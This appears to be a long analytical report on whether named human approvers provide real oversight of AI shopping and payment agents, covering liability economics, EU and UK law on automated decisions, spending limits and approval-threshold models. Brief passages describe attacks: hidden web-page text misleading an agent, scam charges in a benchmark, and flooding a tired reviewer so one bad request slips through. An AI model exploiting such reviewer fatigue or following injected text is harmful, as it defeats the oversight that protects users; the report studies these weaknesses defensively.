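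People want agents to ask before buying. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In the paper's own study, 15 people played shoppers and judged how far an agent could go in 270 cases. The most common kind of answer was that it should confirm first. These results don't show whether people will read an approval screen when they get one.

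Crypto payments that people make themselves give some idea of whether they would check an agent's payments. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) summarises earlier research in which many wallet users clicked through signing prompts as if they were routine, and wrongly assumed that they could reverse a transaction. The prompts were often technically accurate but unreadable. These users were risking their own money, so having something to lose doesn't by itself make people check.

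The second is the payee-name check that European banks introduced in October 2025, which warns people if the name doesn't match the account number. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports a Latvian survey in which 68% of people had noticed the check. Half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. The central bank runs one of these services and the answers are self-reported, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, a warning about one specific problem seems more likely to get someone's attention than a general request for approval.

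Of the evidence from coding and simulated tasks, the findings on hidden consequences probably apply best to payments. A price and a shop's name are much easier to understand than a computer command, and a shopper may well notice "$1,180" instead of "$118". But many important mistakes wouldn't appear on a payment screen. Maria's screen might show the right shoes at the right price without mentioning that her agent bought another pair an hour earlier. A microbusiness owner might see a familiar supplier and a plausible amount, but not recognise that the account number belongs to a fraudster.

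Approval fatigue should matter less to someone whose agent buys a few things a month than to a business whose agents pay hundreds of invoices. However, a personal agent may ask for approval of much more than payments. Someone who has just approved 40 emails and calendar changes may give the payment request that follows no more attention than they gave those.

Pressure is the hardest of the three to judge. Shoppers rarely have a manager waiting for them to finish, but limited stock and expiring discounts can also rush them. Someone whose agent has found the last two tickets to a concert may approve the purchase before checking the date.

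## Does naming a responsible person create oversight, or only someone to blame?

The experiments with coding agents and simulated tasks suggest that people often approve harmful requests. If so, a recorded approval may show whom to charge for a mistake without making the mistake less likely. Some critics of human oversight argue that naming a person can even make things worse.

### The case that responsibility is a fiction

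Applied to AI agents, the argument has five steps:

1. A rule or a contract makes the human of record bear the loss when the agent gets something wrong.
2. That person lacks the information, the time or the power to prevent the mistake.
3. Their signature therefore doesn't make the mistake less likely.
4. The companies that could prevent it, such as the one that built the agent, no longer pay for it, so they have less reason to try.
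5. Naming the person therefore leaves the risk unchanged or increases it.

Step 1 is easy to accept, since several large American banks have written terms along these lines. Step 2 depends on the case, because Maria can see a price on a screen but not hidden text on a web page her agent visited. Step 3 doesn't quite follow from step 2, because someone who can't catch a mistake as it happens may have been able to prevent it by setting a lower limit a week earlier. Step 4 holds only if companies don't suffer when their customers lose money, and sometimes they do.

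*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of how people end up taking the blame for machines. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the tank they used to estimate it was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

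The other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and control passed suddenly to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Although Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors on other planes of the same model, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much flying the software does.

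Elish studied public blame, not legal liability, and chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so the cases don't show how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the public heard.

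Unlike a pilot, a shopper loses money more than reputation, since an order for forty desk lamps is unlikely to make the news. But Elish also warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. The banks' new terms could easily have that effect on their customers.

### Oversight as a loophole

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reached a similar conclusion from 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

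Green first objects that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In one study, London police officers thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

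The second objection is that the policies protect the wrong people. An agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming its staff, then point to the same staff as the safeguard when somebody complains. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

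This evidence applies only partly to payments, because judging whether a defendant will reoffend is much harder than noticing that an order for four lamps has become an order for forty. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so failure isn't inevitable. Green would keep humans involved but require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works before it can use the algorithm. That seems a sensible requirement for banks and agent companies too.

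### What the critics leave out

Defenders of a human of record have good replies, but most of them defend something other than oversight:

| Reply | What it defends |
| --- | --- |
| People are less likely to misuse an agent on purpose if their name is on it | Identification |
| Victims have someone to pursue | Identification and liability |
| Principals have long answered for agents they didn't watch | Liability |
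| The named person chose the agent and set its limits | Oversight, but only in advance |

Naming a responsible person probably deters deliberate abuse. A ticket scalper who has to register a thousand bots under a real name takes a risk that an anonymous scalper doesn't. The deterrent only works if the name is genuine, and it does nothing about honest mistakes, because people can't be deterred from errors they don't know they are making.

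The second reply matters most to people who never agreed to deal with the agent. If an agent floods a small shop with fake orders, the owner can sue a named person without first working out which of several companies caused the fault. The law can then let the named person recover the money from the agent company. This helps the shop only if the named person can pay.

The third reply draws on a very old rule. When a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist on the job, the employer usually has to pay, even if it wasn't watching and did nothing wrong. Courts hold the employer liable because it profits from the deliveries, can choose and train its drivers, and can usually pay more than a driver can. So a lack of oversight isn't by itself a reason to excuse the human of record.

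However, those reasons often weigh against holding a consumer responsible for her agent. The employer has more money and control than the driver, while Maria has less of both than the company that built her agent. She can't retrain it, and if she replaces it, the new one may run on the same model. The comparison works better for a large business that sets up its own agents and can test them first.

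Only the last reply is a defense of oversight. Choosing a reliable agent and giving it a $120 limit can prevent more harm than reading fifty approval requests. But the person needs to know which agents are reliable, and the limit has to cover what matters. Maria's price limit, for example, couldn't stop her agent from buying the wrong size.

### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

Step 4 of the argument, about incentives, is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a typical user an expected $20 a year (the chance of each mistake multiplied by its cost). The provider could cut this loss by $15 with safeguards that cost $2 per user. The user could cut it by $5 by checking the agent's work, which would take $12 worth of their time. These figures are illustrative, and we assume that doing both would cut the loss by the full $20.

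| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Provider only | $2 | $5 | $7 |
| User only | $12 | $15 | $27 |
| Both | $14 | $0 | $14 |

The best result is for the provider to add the safeguards and the user not to check. If the user bears the whole loss, this may not happen. The provider would spend $2 on safeguards and save nothing, and the user would spend $12 on checking to save $5. Neither has a financial reason to act, so the loss stays at $20 even though the user's name is on every record.

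Bearing only part of the loss could change the provider's decision. If it pays a share *s*, the safeguards save it 15*s* dollars, which exceeds their $2 cost once *s* is above about 13%. Making the provider refund a fifth of its users' losses would be enough.

The answer changes if a clear screen cuts the user's cost of checking to $2. Both sides should then take care, but a user who gets every loss refunded has no reason to check. Checking saves the user 5(1 − *s*) dollars, where *s* is the provider's share of the loss. This is more than $2 when *s* is below 60%, so any provider share between 13% and 60% would lead both to take care.

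Economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) analyses the general problem. An injurer spends *x* on care and a victim spends *y*, and the expected loss *L(x, y)* falls as either spends more. The aim is to minimise the total, *x + y + L(x, y)*. If one party always bears the loss, the other spends nothing on care. But if the injurer pays only when it was careless, both take the right amount of care, the injurer to avoid liability and the victim because they bear any remaining loss. Both also take the right amount of care if the injurer pays unless the victim was careless.

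In the first example, a court could hold the provider liable unless it had added the $2 safeguards. The provider would add them, and the user would bear the remaining $5. The court would need to know what the safeguards cost and whether the provider had them, which is hard with software that changes every week. In Shavell's model, even a well-designed rule also doesn't give both sides the right incentive for how much of the activity to do, such as how many purchases a user delegates.

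Markets can sometimes fix the problem without a court:

- **Competition.** A provider that adds the safeguards could charge $3 more, and its users would still be $12 better off. Shavell likewise found that sellers take care without liability when customers know the risk. But few shoppers can tell a $5 agent from a $20 one.
- **Contracts.** A provider can promise refunds, as the seller of the agent that ordered the forty lamps did. A company running 5,000 agents faces an expected loss of $100,000 a year, so it has a good reason to negotiate for this. Someone with one agent will usually accept the standard terms.
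- **Insurance.** An insurer could charge less to cover agents with the safeguards. It needs enough claims data to tell them apart, and a $20 risk is barely worth the paperwork unless the provider insures all its users together.

None of these helps much when the loss falls on a stranger, because the stranger isn't the provider's customer and doesn't affect its sales.

### A model of who should control access

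In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study the related question of whether a platform or a user should decide if an agent may operate the user's account. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest, then bargain over the gains. They assume that the investments reinforce one another, that no contract can fix them in advance, and that each party's share depends on what it could achieve without the others.

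If the platform can block agents at will, the user and the provider invest too little, because the platform can demand most of the benefit later. If the user has a right to bring an agent, they invest more, but the provider still neglects safety because the bargaining formula gives it only a third of the benefit from reducing the risk. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", under which the platform must admit an agent that meets a verified safety standard and may refuse any other.

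In their simulation, the share of the best possible welfare that each arrangement loses is:

| Who controls the agent's access | Welfare lost |
| --- | --- |
| Platform | 19.5% |
| User | 17.5% |
| Certification | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu say they chose the parameters to illustrate the model and didn't estimate them from data. Their formula defines welfare as output minus the cost of risk and investment. With their figures, it gives about 6.5 for the best possible case, not the 10.90 they report, and that is lower than the roughly 7.9 it gives for platform control. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but the argument about investment doesn't depend on them.

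The model supports step 4 of the fiction argument, since the provider underinvests in safety when others bear the harm. It can't test step 2, because Zhang and Xu assume that a user's monitoring never prevents harm. They count monitoring as part of the user's investment, but make the risk depend only on what the provider spends. The safety benefit of certification is small. In their online shopping scenario, $3.73 billion of the annual gain from certification comes from more productive investment and $0.05 billion from lower risk.

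They also suggest how to divide liability. The provider would be liable for an agent that exceeds its authority, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. They acknowledge that these rules don't follow from their model, but the division is still sensible. It is nearly the opposite of Wells Fargo's terms for an agent that exceeds its authority.

### Three other kinds of signature

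Long before AI agents, people signed for things they hadn't checked. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies in many states could repossess a home only with a statement from someone who swore to personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010 an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking the facts in them, or about one a minute if he did nothing else at work. The practice became known as robo-signing.

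Those signatures removed a check, because judges relied on the signed statements instead of examining the loans. But the signers didn't end up taking the blame for more powerful people. The paper trail eventually led to those people, though too late for many homeowners. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which covered robo-signing and other abuses. The former president of DocX, a company whose staff had forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, went to prison.

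Robo-signers often lacked the expertise to judge a loan, but expertise alone doesn't ensure oversight. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and a doctor signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report's portrayal and said the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The doctors were qualified to judge the claims and had the authority to approve them, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A wrong refusal also harmed the patient more than Cigna, much as an agent's mistake can harm the user more than the provider.

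Company accounts are a more encouraging case. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American public company have had to certify its financial reports personally. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

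Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates increased for years before the Act and fell after it. But companies also cut research spending and changed other business decisions more often to improve their figures, so they probably replaced some of the old manipulation with this kind. Certification arrived with stricter audits and a new audit regulator, so the effect of certification alone is hard to isolate.

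Studies found different investor reactions to a one-off order in the summer of 2002 that required executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Hirtle (2006) found that bank holding companies' shares rose when their executives certified, and rose more where outsiders found the bank hard to judge. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) looked at a wider range of companies and found almost no reaction. Certification also doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, the former head of HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was acquitted in 2005 despite a huge accounting fraud at the company.

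Still, this is the best evidence that a signature can change behaviour. But the executives have weeks to prepare, staff who can investigate, and the power to change the system that produces the numbers. Many companies also make lower managers sign for their own departments first. A consumer who taps "approve" has almost none of these advantages.

### How the law recognises a token human

European data protection law has had to distinguish real human review from review in name only. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. It protects the people a company makes decisions about, so it could apply if a bank's software closed Maria's account, but not if her own agent bought the wrong shoes.

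The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole. Green points out that, read literally, any nominal human involvement is enough to escape the article, so companies have a reason to add someone who approves decisions without really reviewing them. European data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidance that requires more than "a token gesture" and says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

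The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber in April 2023. Four drivers had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers. It found that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says that Uber couldn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and that there was no sign it had let these drivers give their side. The court also had no examples or figures of a conversation with a driver settling the outcome, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost on this point because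 Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation.

The court therefore left open whether two reviewers could be enough, but it expected Uber to prove that they made a difference. That is hard for a company with no records of its reviewers changing anything. Still, the fourth driver's case suggests that a fairly modest amount of contact can meet the test, even though an interview can show that somebody listened without showing that the driver's answers could have changed the result.

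*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses the Uber ruling alongside a German case about credit scores. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

Regulators can also penalize companies for leaving humans out of decisions entirely. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver suspensions and deactivations with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In a March 2025 draft on human intervention, the same authority had argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule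 an algorithm and use it when warranted, PPC Land reports.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test. Under its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. But the Act keeps the general restriction on solely automated decisions only for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. A company can automate most others if it tells people, lets them challenge the decision and gives them access to a human.

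Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties cover only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Shopping and paying aren't on the list, so the duties could cover a bank's lending system but wouldn't normally cover Maria's agent. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" changes postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

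### A test for a named person

The sign-off cases and the legal rules share enough to suggest five questions to ask about any human of record. Someone who fails one may still be useful to a court or a creditor, but should not count as a safeguard.

1. **Information.** Can they see the facts that would make them refuse? A screen that shows a supplier's name but not its new account number fails.
2. **Time.** Can they consider those facts before the money moves? To find out, divide the hours available by the number of decisions. At Cigna the answer was 1.2 seconds.
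3. **Competence.** Would they recognise a mistake if they saw one? This depends on the task, and an expert in software may know nothing about invoices.
4. **Power to refuse.** Can they stop the action without being punished for the delay, and does the agent wait if they don't answer?
5. **A measurable effect on outcomes.** Do fewer bad actions go through, or do they cost less, because this person is there?

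The fifth question is the hardest to satisfy, and the laws mostly leave it out, although the Amsterdam court came close to asking it. The company has to compare results with and without the reviewer, or include some known mistakes and see how many the reviewer catches. Counting refusals isn't enough, because people can overrule a machine often and still make the results worse, as the American judges showed. A low count doesn't prove failure either, because the agent may make few mistakes.

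The IT contractor at the architecture firm shows why one question isn't enough. The contractor had the power to switch the agent off, but the agent ordered the lamps at night, when the contractor was probably asleep. Even if the contractor had been awake, they might have allowed the order, because nobody had told them how many desk lamps the firm needed.

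## What would make the named person's oversight real?

Forty desk lamps at $40 each cost $1,600, which is within the architecture firm's limit of $2,000 a month. A limit of $300 per order would also have stopped the agent, even with the IT contractor asleep. Limits are the best place to start because they don't depend on anyone's attention. People can then concentrate on the payments that limits handle badly.

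### Limits that work while everyone is asleep

Somebody has to set a limit before the agent starts, and ordinary code has to enforce it somewhere the agent can't change. Each kind of limit misses something:

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap per payment | One large mistake | Many small ones |
| Cap on the total | A long run of payments | Everything up to the cap |
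| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | The wrong goods from an approved shop |
| Expiry | Use of a forgotten permission | Mistakes made before the deadline |
| Delay | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
| Reversal | Lasting loss | Payments that nobody can recall |

A cap on each payment does little without a cap on total spending, which should cover all of a customer's agents together. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes crypto wallet software that deducts whatever a sub-agent spends from the budget of the agent above it. With this software, the three hotel agents in the earlier example couldn't overspend the family's holiday budget.

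Caps also block purchases the user wanted. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that charges agents for data and refuses any payment above $10, or any that would take the day's total above $100. In simulated runs, these limits cut spending from $550 to $400 and the share of requests that succeeded from 66.7% to 52.8%. The runs included overspending and forged payments as well as normal requests, so the lower success rate doesn't show how many useful purchases the limits blocked.

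Code can also check a payment against the agent's receipts and the seller's list price. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, agents paid again for data they had already bought in 52 of the 108 cases where sellers asked them to, and they accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. These two mistakes made up about four fifths of the scams that succeeded, and a program could have caught both by comparing two numbers. The choice of agent also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The company behind the benchmark sells access to these models, but the grading relied on settled payments, which are hard to dispute.

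Limits tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach. Users widen those boundaries whenever they click "always allow", and none of the products had a good way to narrow them again. An expiry date forces someone to renew the permission, though people may start to renew it without thinking. Old permissions can also override new limits. Under AESP's rules, a payment goes through if any of the agent's active policies allows it, so adding a strict policy has no effect until the owner removes the loose one.

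A delay gives somebody time to notice a mistake. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay does little harm when an invoice is due in 30 days, but it could make the user miss out on concert tickets. It also achieves nothing if nobody looks at the payment in the meantime.

Reversal is probably the most underrated of these limits. If Maria can return the size 7 shoes her agent mistakenly bought, she only has to pay the postage and go to the post office. She could tell her agent to prefer refundable purchases when they are worth the extra price. Paying $60 more to make $2,000 flights refundable breaks even if there is a 3% chance of having to cancel them. Stablecoins are a poor choice for reversibility because the buyer can't recall a payment after it settles and has to rely on the seller's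 goodwill for a refund.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to apply four safeguards to any action that matters: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These organisations often won't know whether a person or an agent is clicking, and the safeguards all work on agents that show no credential.

### When the agent should ask

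Limits can't catch a wrong purchase that fits inside them, so an agent sometimes has to ask. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* that the payment is wrong, the loss *L* that nobody could recover afterwards, the chance *d* that the person would catch the mistake, and the cost *c* of asking. The question prevents an expected loss of *p × L × d*, so the agent should ask if

*p × L × d > c*, which is the same as *L > c / (p × d)*.

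Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong, the person catches 60% of mistakes, and answering a question takes 15 seconds, which costs $0.083 at $20 an hour. The agent should then ask when more than about $28 is at stake. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 20%, the threshold rises to about $83. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late. At those rates, the thresholds would be about $98 and $333.

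The amount at risk, *L*, is often much smaller than the price. A $218 order that the user can return for $8 puts only $8 at risk, so the agent doesn't need to ask. The agent should ask about a non-refundable $90 ticket, even if the person catches only 20% of mistakes.

The hardest number to find is *p*. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, 119 of 960 payment runs (12.4%) contained a payment or budget error. At that rate, the threshold would be only about $1. Many of the tasks contained traps, so ordinary shopping should produce fewer errors. The three best models made no such errors in 80 tasks each, but a model with a true error rate of 3.7% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing that a model's rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without an error, so a provider that assumes *p* = 0.5% is guessing until somebody runs that many.

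People also refuse some good requests, which adds to *c*. If they wrongly refuse one in ten and each wrong refusal costs $1, *c* rises by about 10 cents and the threshold rises from $28 to $61.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more common rule, in which the agent asks if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over a set budget. This rule is easier to program, but any one condition is enough, so the agent would ask about an irreversible three-cent purchase of data. The question would cost nearly three times as much as the data. The rule also leaves out *d*, so the agent would ask a tired reviewer as readily as a fresh one.

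Each question takes 15 seconds of the reviewer's time, and the fatigue it adds can make later answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for 25 requests, then reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% under the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64% of actions. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones.

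Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it on people, so the simulation shows that more questions can make a system less safe, but not how often this happens. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also assumes a curve, but one that seems more realistic, in which accuracy rises as the reviewer warms up and then falls. If each question lowers *d* by half a percentage point for the next ten questions, and each of those carries an expected loss of $0.50, then each question has a hidden cost of 2.5 cents, which would raise *c* in the rule by about 30%.

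Under this rule, the agent stops asking as *d* approaches zero, even though mistakes are as likely as ever. A low *d* means that asking won't help, but the payment may still be unsafe. If *p × L* is large and nobody is likely to catch a mistake, the agent should refuse the payment, delay it, or work under a lower cap.

One person may also have several agents waiting for answers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can search for missing information themselves, ask, or carry on with other work. They found that no ranking computed separately for each agent is optimal, since answering one question makes all the others wait. In 864 synthetic cases, the average modelled cost of their method was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, such as asking about the hotel while it is still comparing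 flights and withdrawing the question if it finds the answer in an old email. The model doesn't account for careless answers, because it assumes that the person is always correct.

### Checking partway through a task

The rule treats each payment separately, but a bad purchase often starts with an earlier mistake. Wagman's agent chose the wrong weekend before it booked the flights. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines when an agent should stop during a longer task so the user can check its progress.

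They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps, found the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers turned this into a model of the user's expected time. If the user last checked at step *i* and will next check at step *j*, the expected time to finish is

*T(i, j) = C + q × R(j) + Σ f(m) × [D(m) + F + E(m) + R(m − 1)]*.

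*C* is the time to check, *q* is the chance that every step since *i* is right, and *R(j)* is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. *f(m)* is the chance that the first error was at step *m*, given that something is wrong. *D*, *F* and *E* are the times to find the error, correct it and redo the work. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time.

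In the paper's shopping task, each of the eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right. A user who checks only at the end therefore has a 66% chance of finding an error, and may have to search and redo up to eight steps. A user who checks after four steps has a 41% chance of finding an error, and at most four steps to search.

Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, they finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

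| | Confirmation model | *p × L × d > c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it minimises | The user's time | Lost money plus the cost of asking |
| What happens after an error | The agent redoes the work | The money may be gone |
| Whether the person catches errors | Always, once they check | With probability *d* |
| Effect of earlier mistakes | They carry over to later steps | Ignored |

The confirmation model counts only time, so adding pasta to a cart counts the same as buying a non-refundable ticket if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting the money and risk involved in redoing a step, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Until someone makes these changes, it seems best to use the model to decide when to check the plan and the simpler rule to decide whether to ask again before paying.

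The participants had more reason than ordinary shoppers to be alert, because six of their seven trials contained an error. Better agents would also weaken the case for checkpoints. If each step were right 99.5% of the time, an eight-step task would go wrong only about 4% of the time, and stopping halfway to check would rarely save much.

### Does the approver have authority?

In a company, even an attentive approver may not have the authority to approve a payment. They may have left the job last week, or be allowed to approve only half the amount. The bank often can't tell, because the company keeps its approval rules in its own systems.

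The protocol that Blackburn and colleagues describe in *Provable Authority* checks this at the moment of payment. In their example, a company lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A payment then goes through five steps:

1. The system records the exact payment, including the payee's bank account, and computes a hash of it.
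2. It checks the company's current record of who may approve what. If Jane has lost her authority since she set up the agent, the payment fails, even though her signature on the original permission is still genuine.
3. It reserves the amount. If two $4,000 payments arrive when only $5,000 of the month's limit remains, one gets the reservation and the system refuses the other.
4. If the payment exceeds the agent's limits, people with their own authority must approve that same hash, so a later change of bank account voids their approvals.
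5. The system checks everything again and issues a permission that works once, for that payment only.

If Jane approves a $50,000 payment that the agent proposed, the agent's own limit stays at $5,000. This is a good answer to "always allow", because one exception doesn't become a standing permission. The protocol also guards against double payments by requiring the system to find out what happened to a payment before retrying it after a failed connection.

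None of this ensures that Jane read the invoice. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised person can be deceived or collude with others. A saved copy of the approval rules may also be slightly out of date, so someone who has just lost their authority could still get a payment through.

AESP is designed for one owner, not a company with changing staff. It checks eight things about each payment: the amount, time of day, payee, blockchain, type of transaction, whether it is a first payment, remaining balance and budget. The owner can freeze an agent, which cancels its pending requests and blocks new payments but can't recall money already sent.

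When a payment fails one of AESP's checks, AESP asks the owner whether to approve it. If an attacker makes the agent try to send $10,000, the owner's refusal may be all that stops the payment. If the owner doesn't answer, the request expires after 30 minutes by default and the payment doesn't happen. But AESP doesn't cap how many requests an agent can send, and Wang leaves approval fatigue to future work. When a payment that fails a check could cause a large loss, it would be better for AESP to refuse it automatically.

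The designs described so far are at different stages:

| Design | What exists | What anyone has tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Provable Authority* | A company's design for its own payment system | No results reported |
| AESP | Open-source software | 208 software tests. The trials of security and speed are only planned |
| APEX | A prototype | Simulated payments |
| Turan's reviewer model | Open-source software | A simulation with assumed fatigue |
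| Confirmation model | A scheduling program | 48 people with a simulated agent |

### Measures aimed at the reviewer

**A cap on the named person's workload would help make the oversight real.** Cervical cancer screening in the United States offers a useful precedent, because technicians look for rare abnormalities among many normal slides, much like someone reviewing an agent's payments. Federal rules let a technician examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours. A supervisor sets each technician's own limit and reviews it at least every six months, and the laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the slides that technicians judged normal.

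A company could similarly cap how many approvals, or how many agents, one person handles. The system also needs a rule for requests that arrive after the cap is reached. If it approves them automatically, an attacker can get a request through by using up the reviewer's allowance first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of requests should narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. It also proposes recording each approval against a named person, so that a careless one can be traced. That makes it easier to blame the reviewer but doesn't give them more time to read. The main drawback of a cap is that it delays requests or requires the company to pay another reviewer.

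**Known-bad test requests.** A company can measure *d* by occasionally inserting a request that the reviewer should refuse, and blocking the payment if the reviewer approves it. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The tests may also help reviewers stay alert by making bad requests less rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching simulated bags missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

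Measuring vigilance takes a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. Running 20 tests at two a week would take ten weeks, which is practical for a company but not for a shopper whose agent buys three things a month. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, which would make *d* look better than it is.

Tests seem more useful for measuring people than for improving them. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training were only 1.7% less likely to fail. A company that finds a low *d* should probably change the limits or the approval screen before it blames the reviewer. It could, for example, try a screen that puts the consequence first.

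A second approver could catch mistakes that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of mistakes, together they would catch 84%, provided they check independently and either can refuse. In practice, their checks may not be independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had already told the second what to expect. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors.

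A second approver should see the original invoice before seeing the first person's decision. A second review takes at least as much time as the first, so it makes sense for a $50,000 payment but not for an order of desk lamps. Someone who runs a business alone has no second approver.

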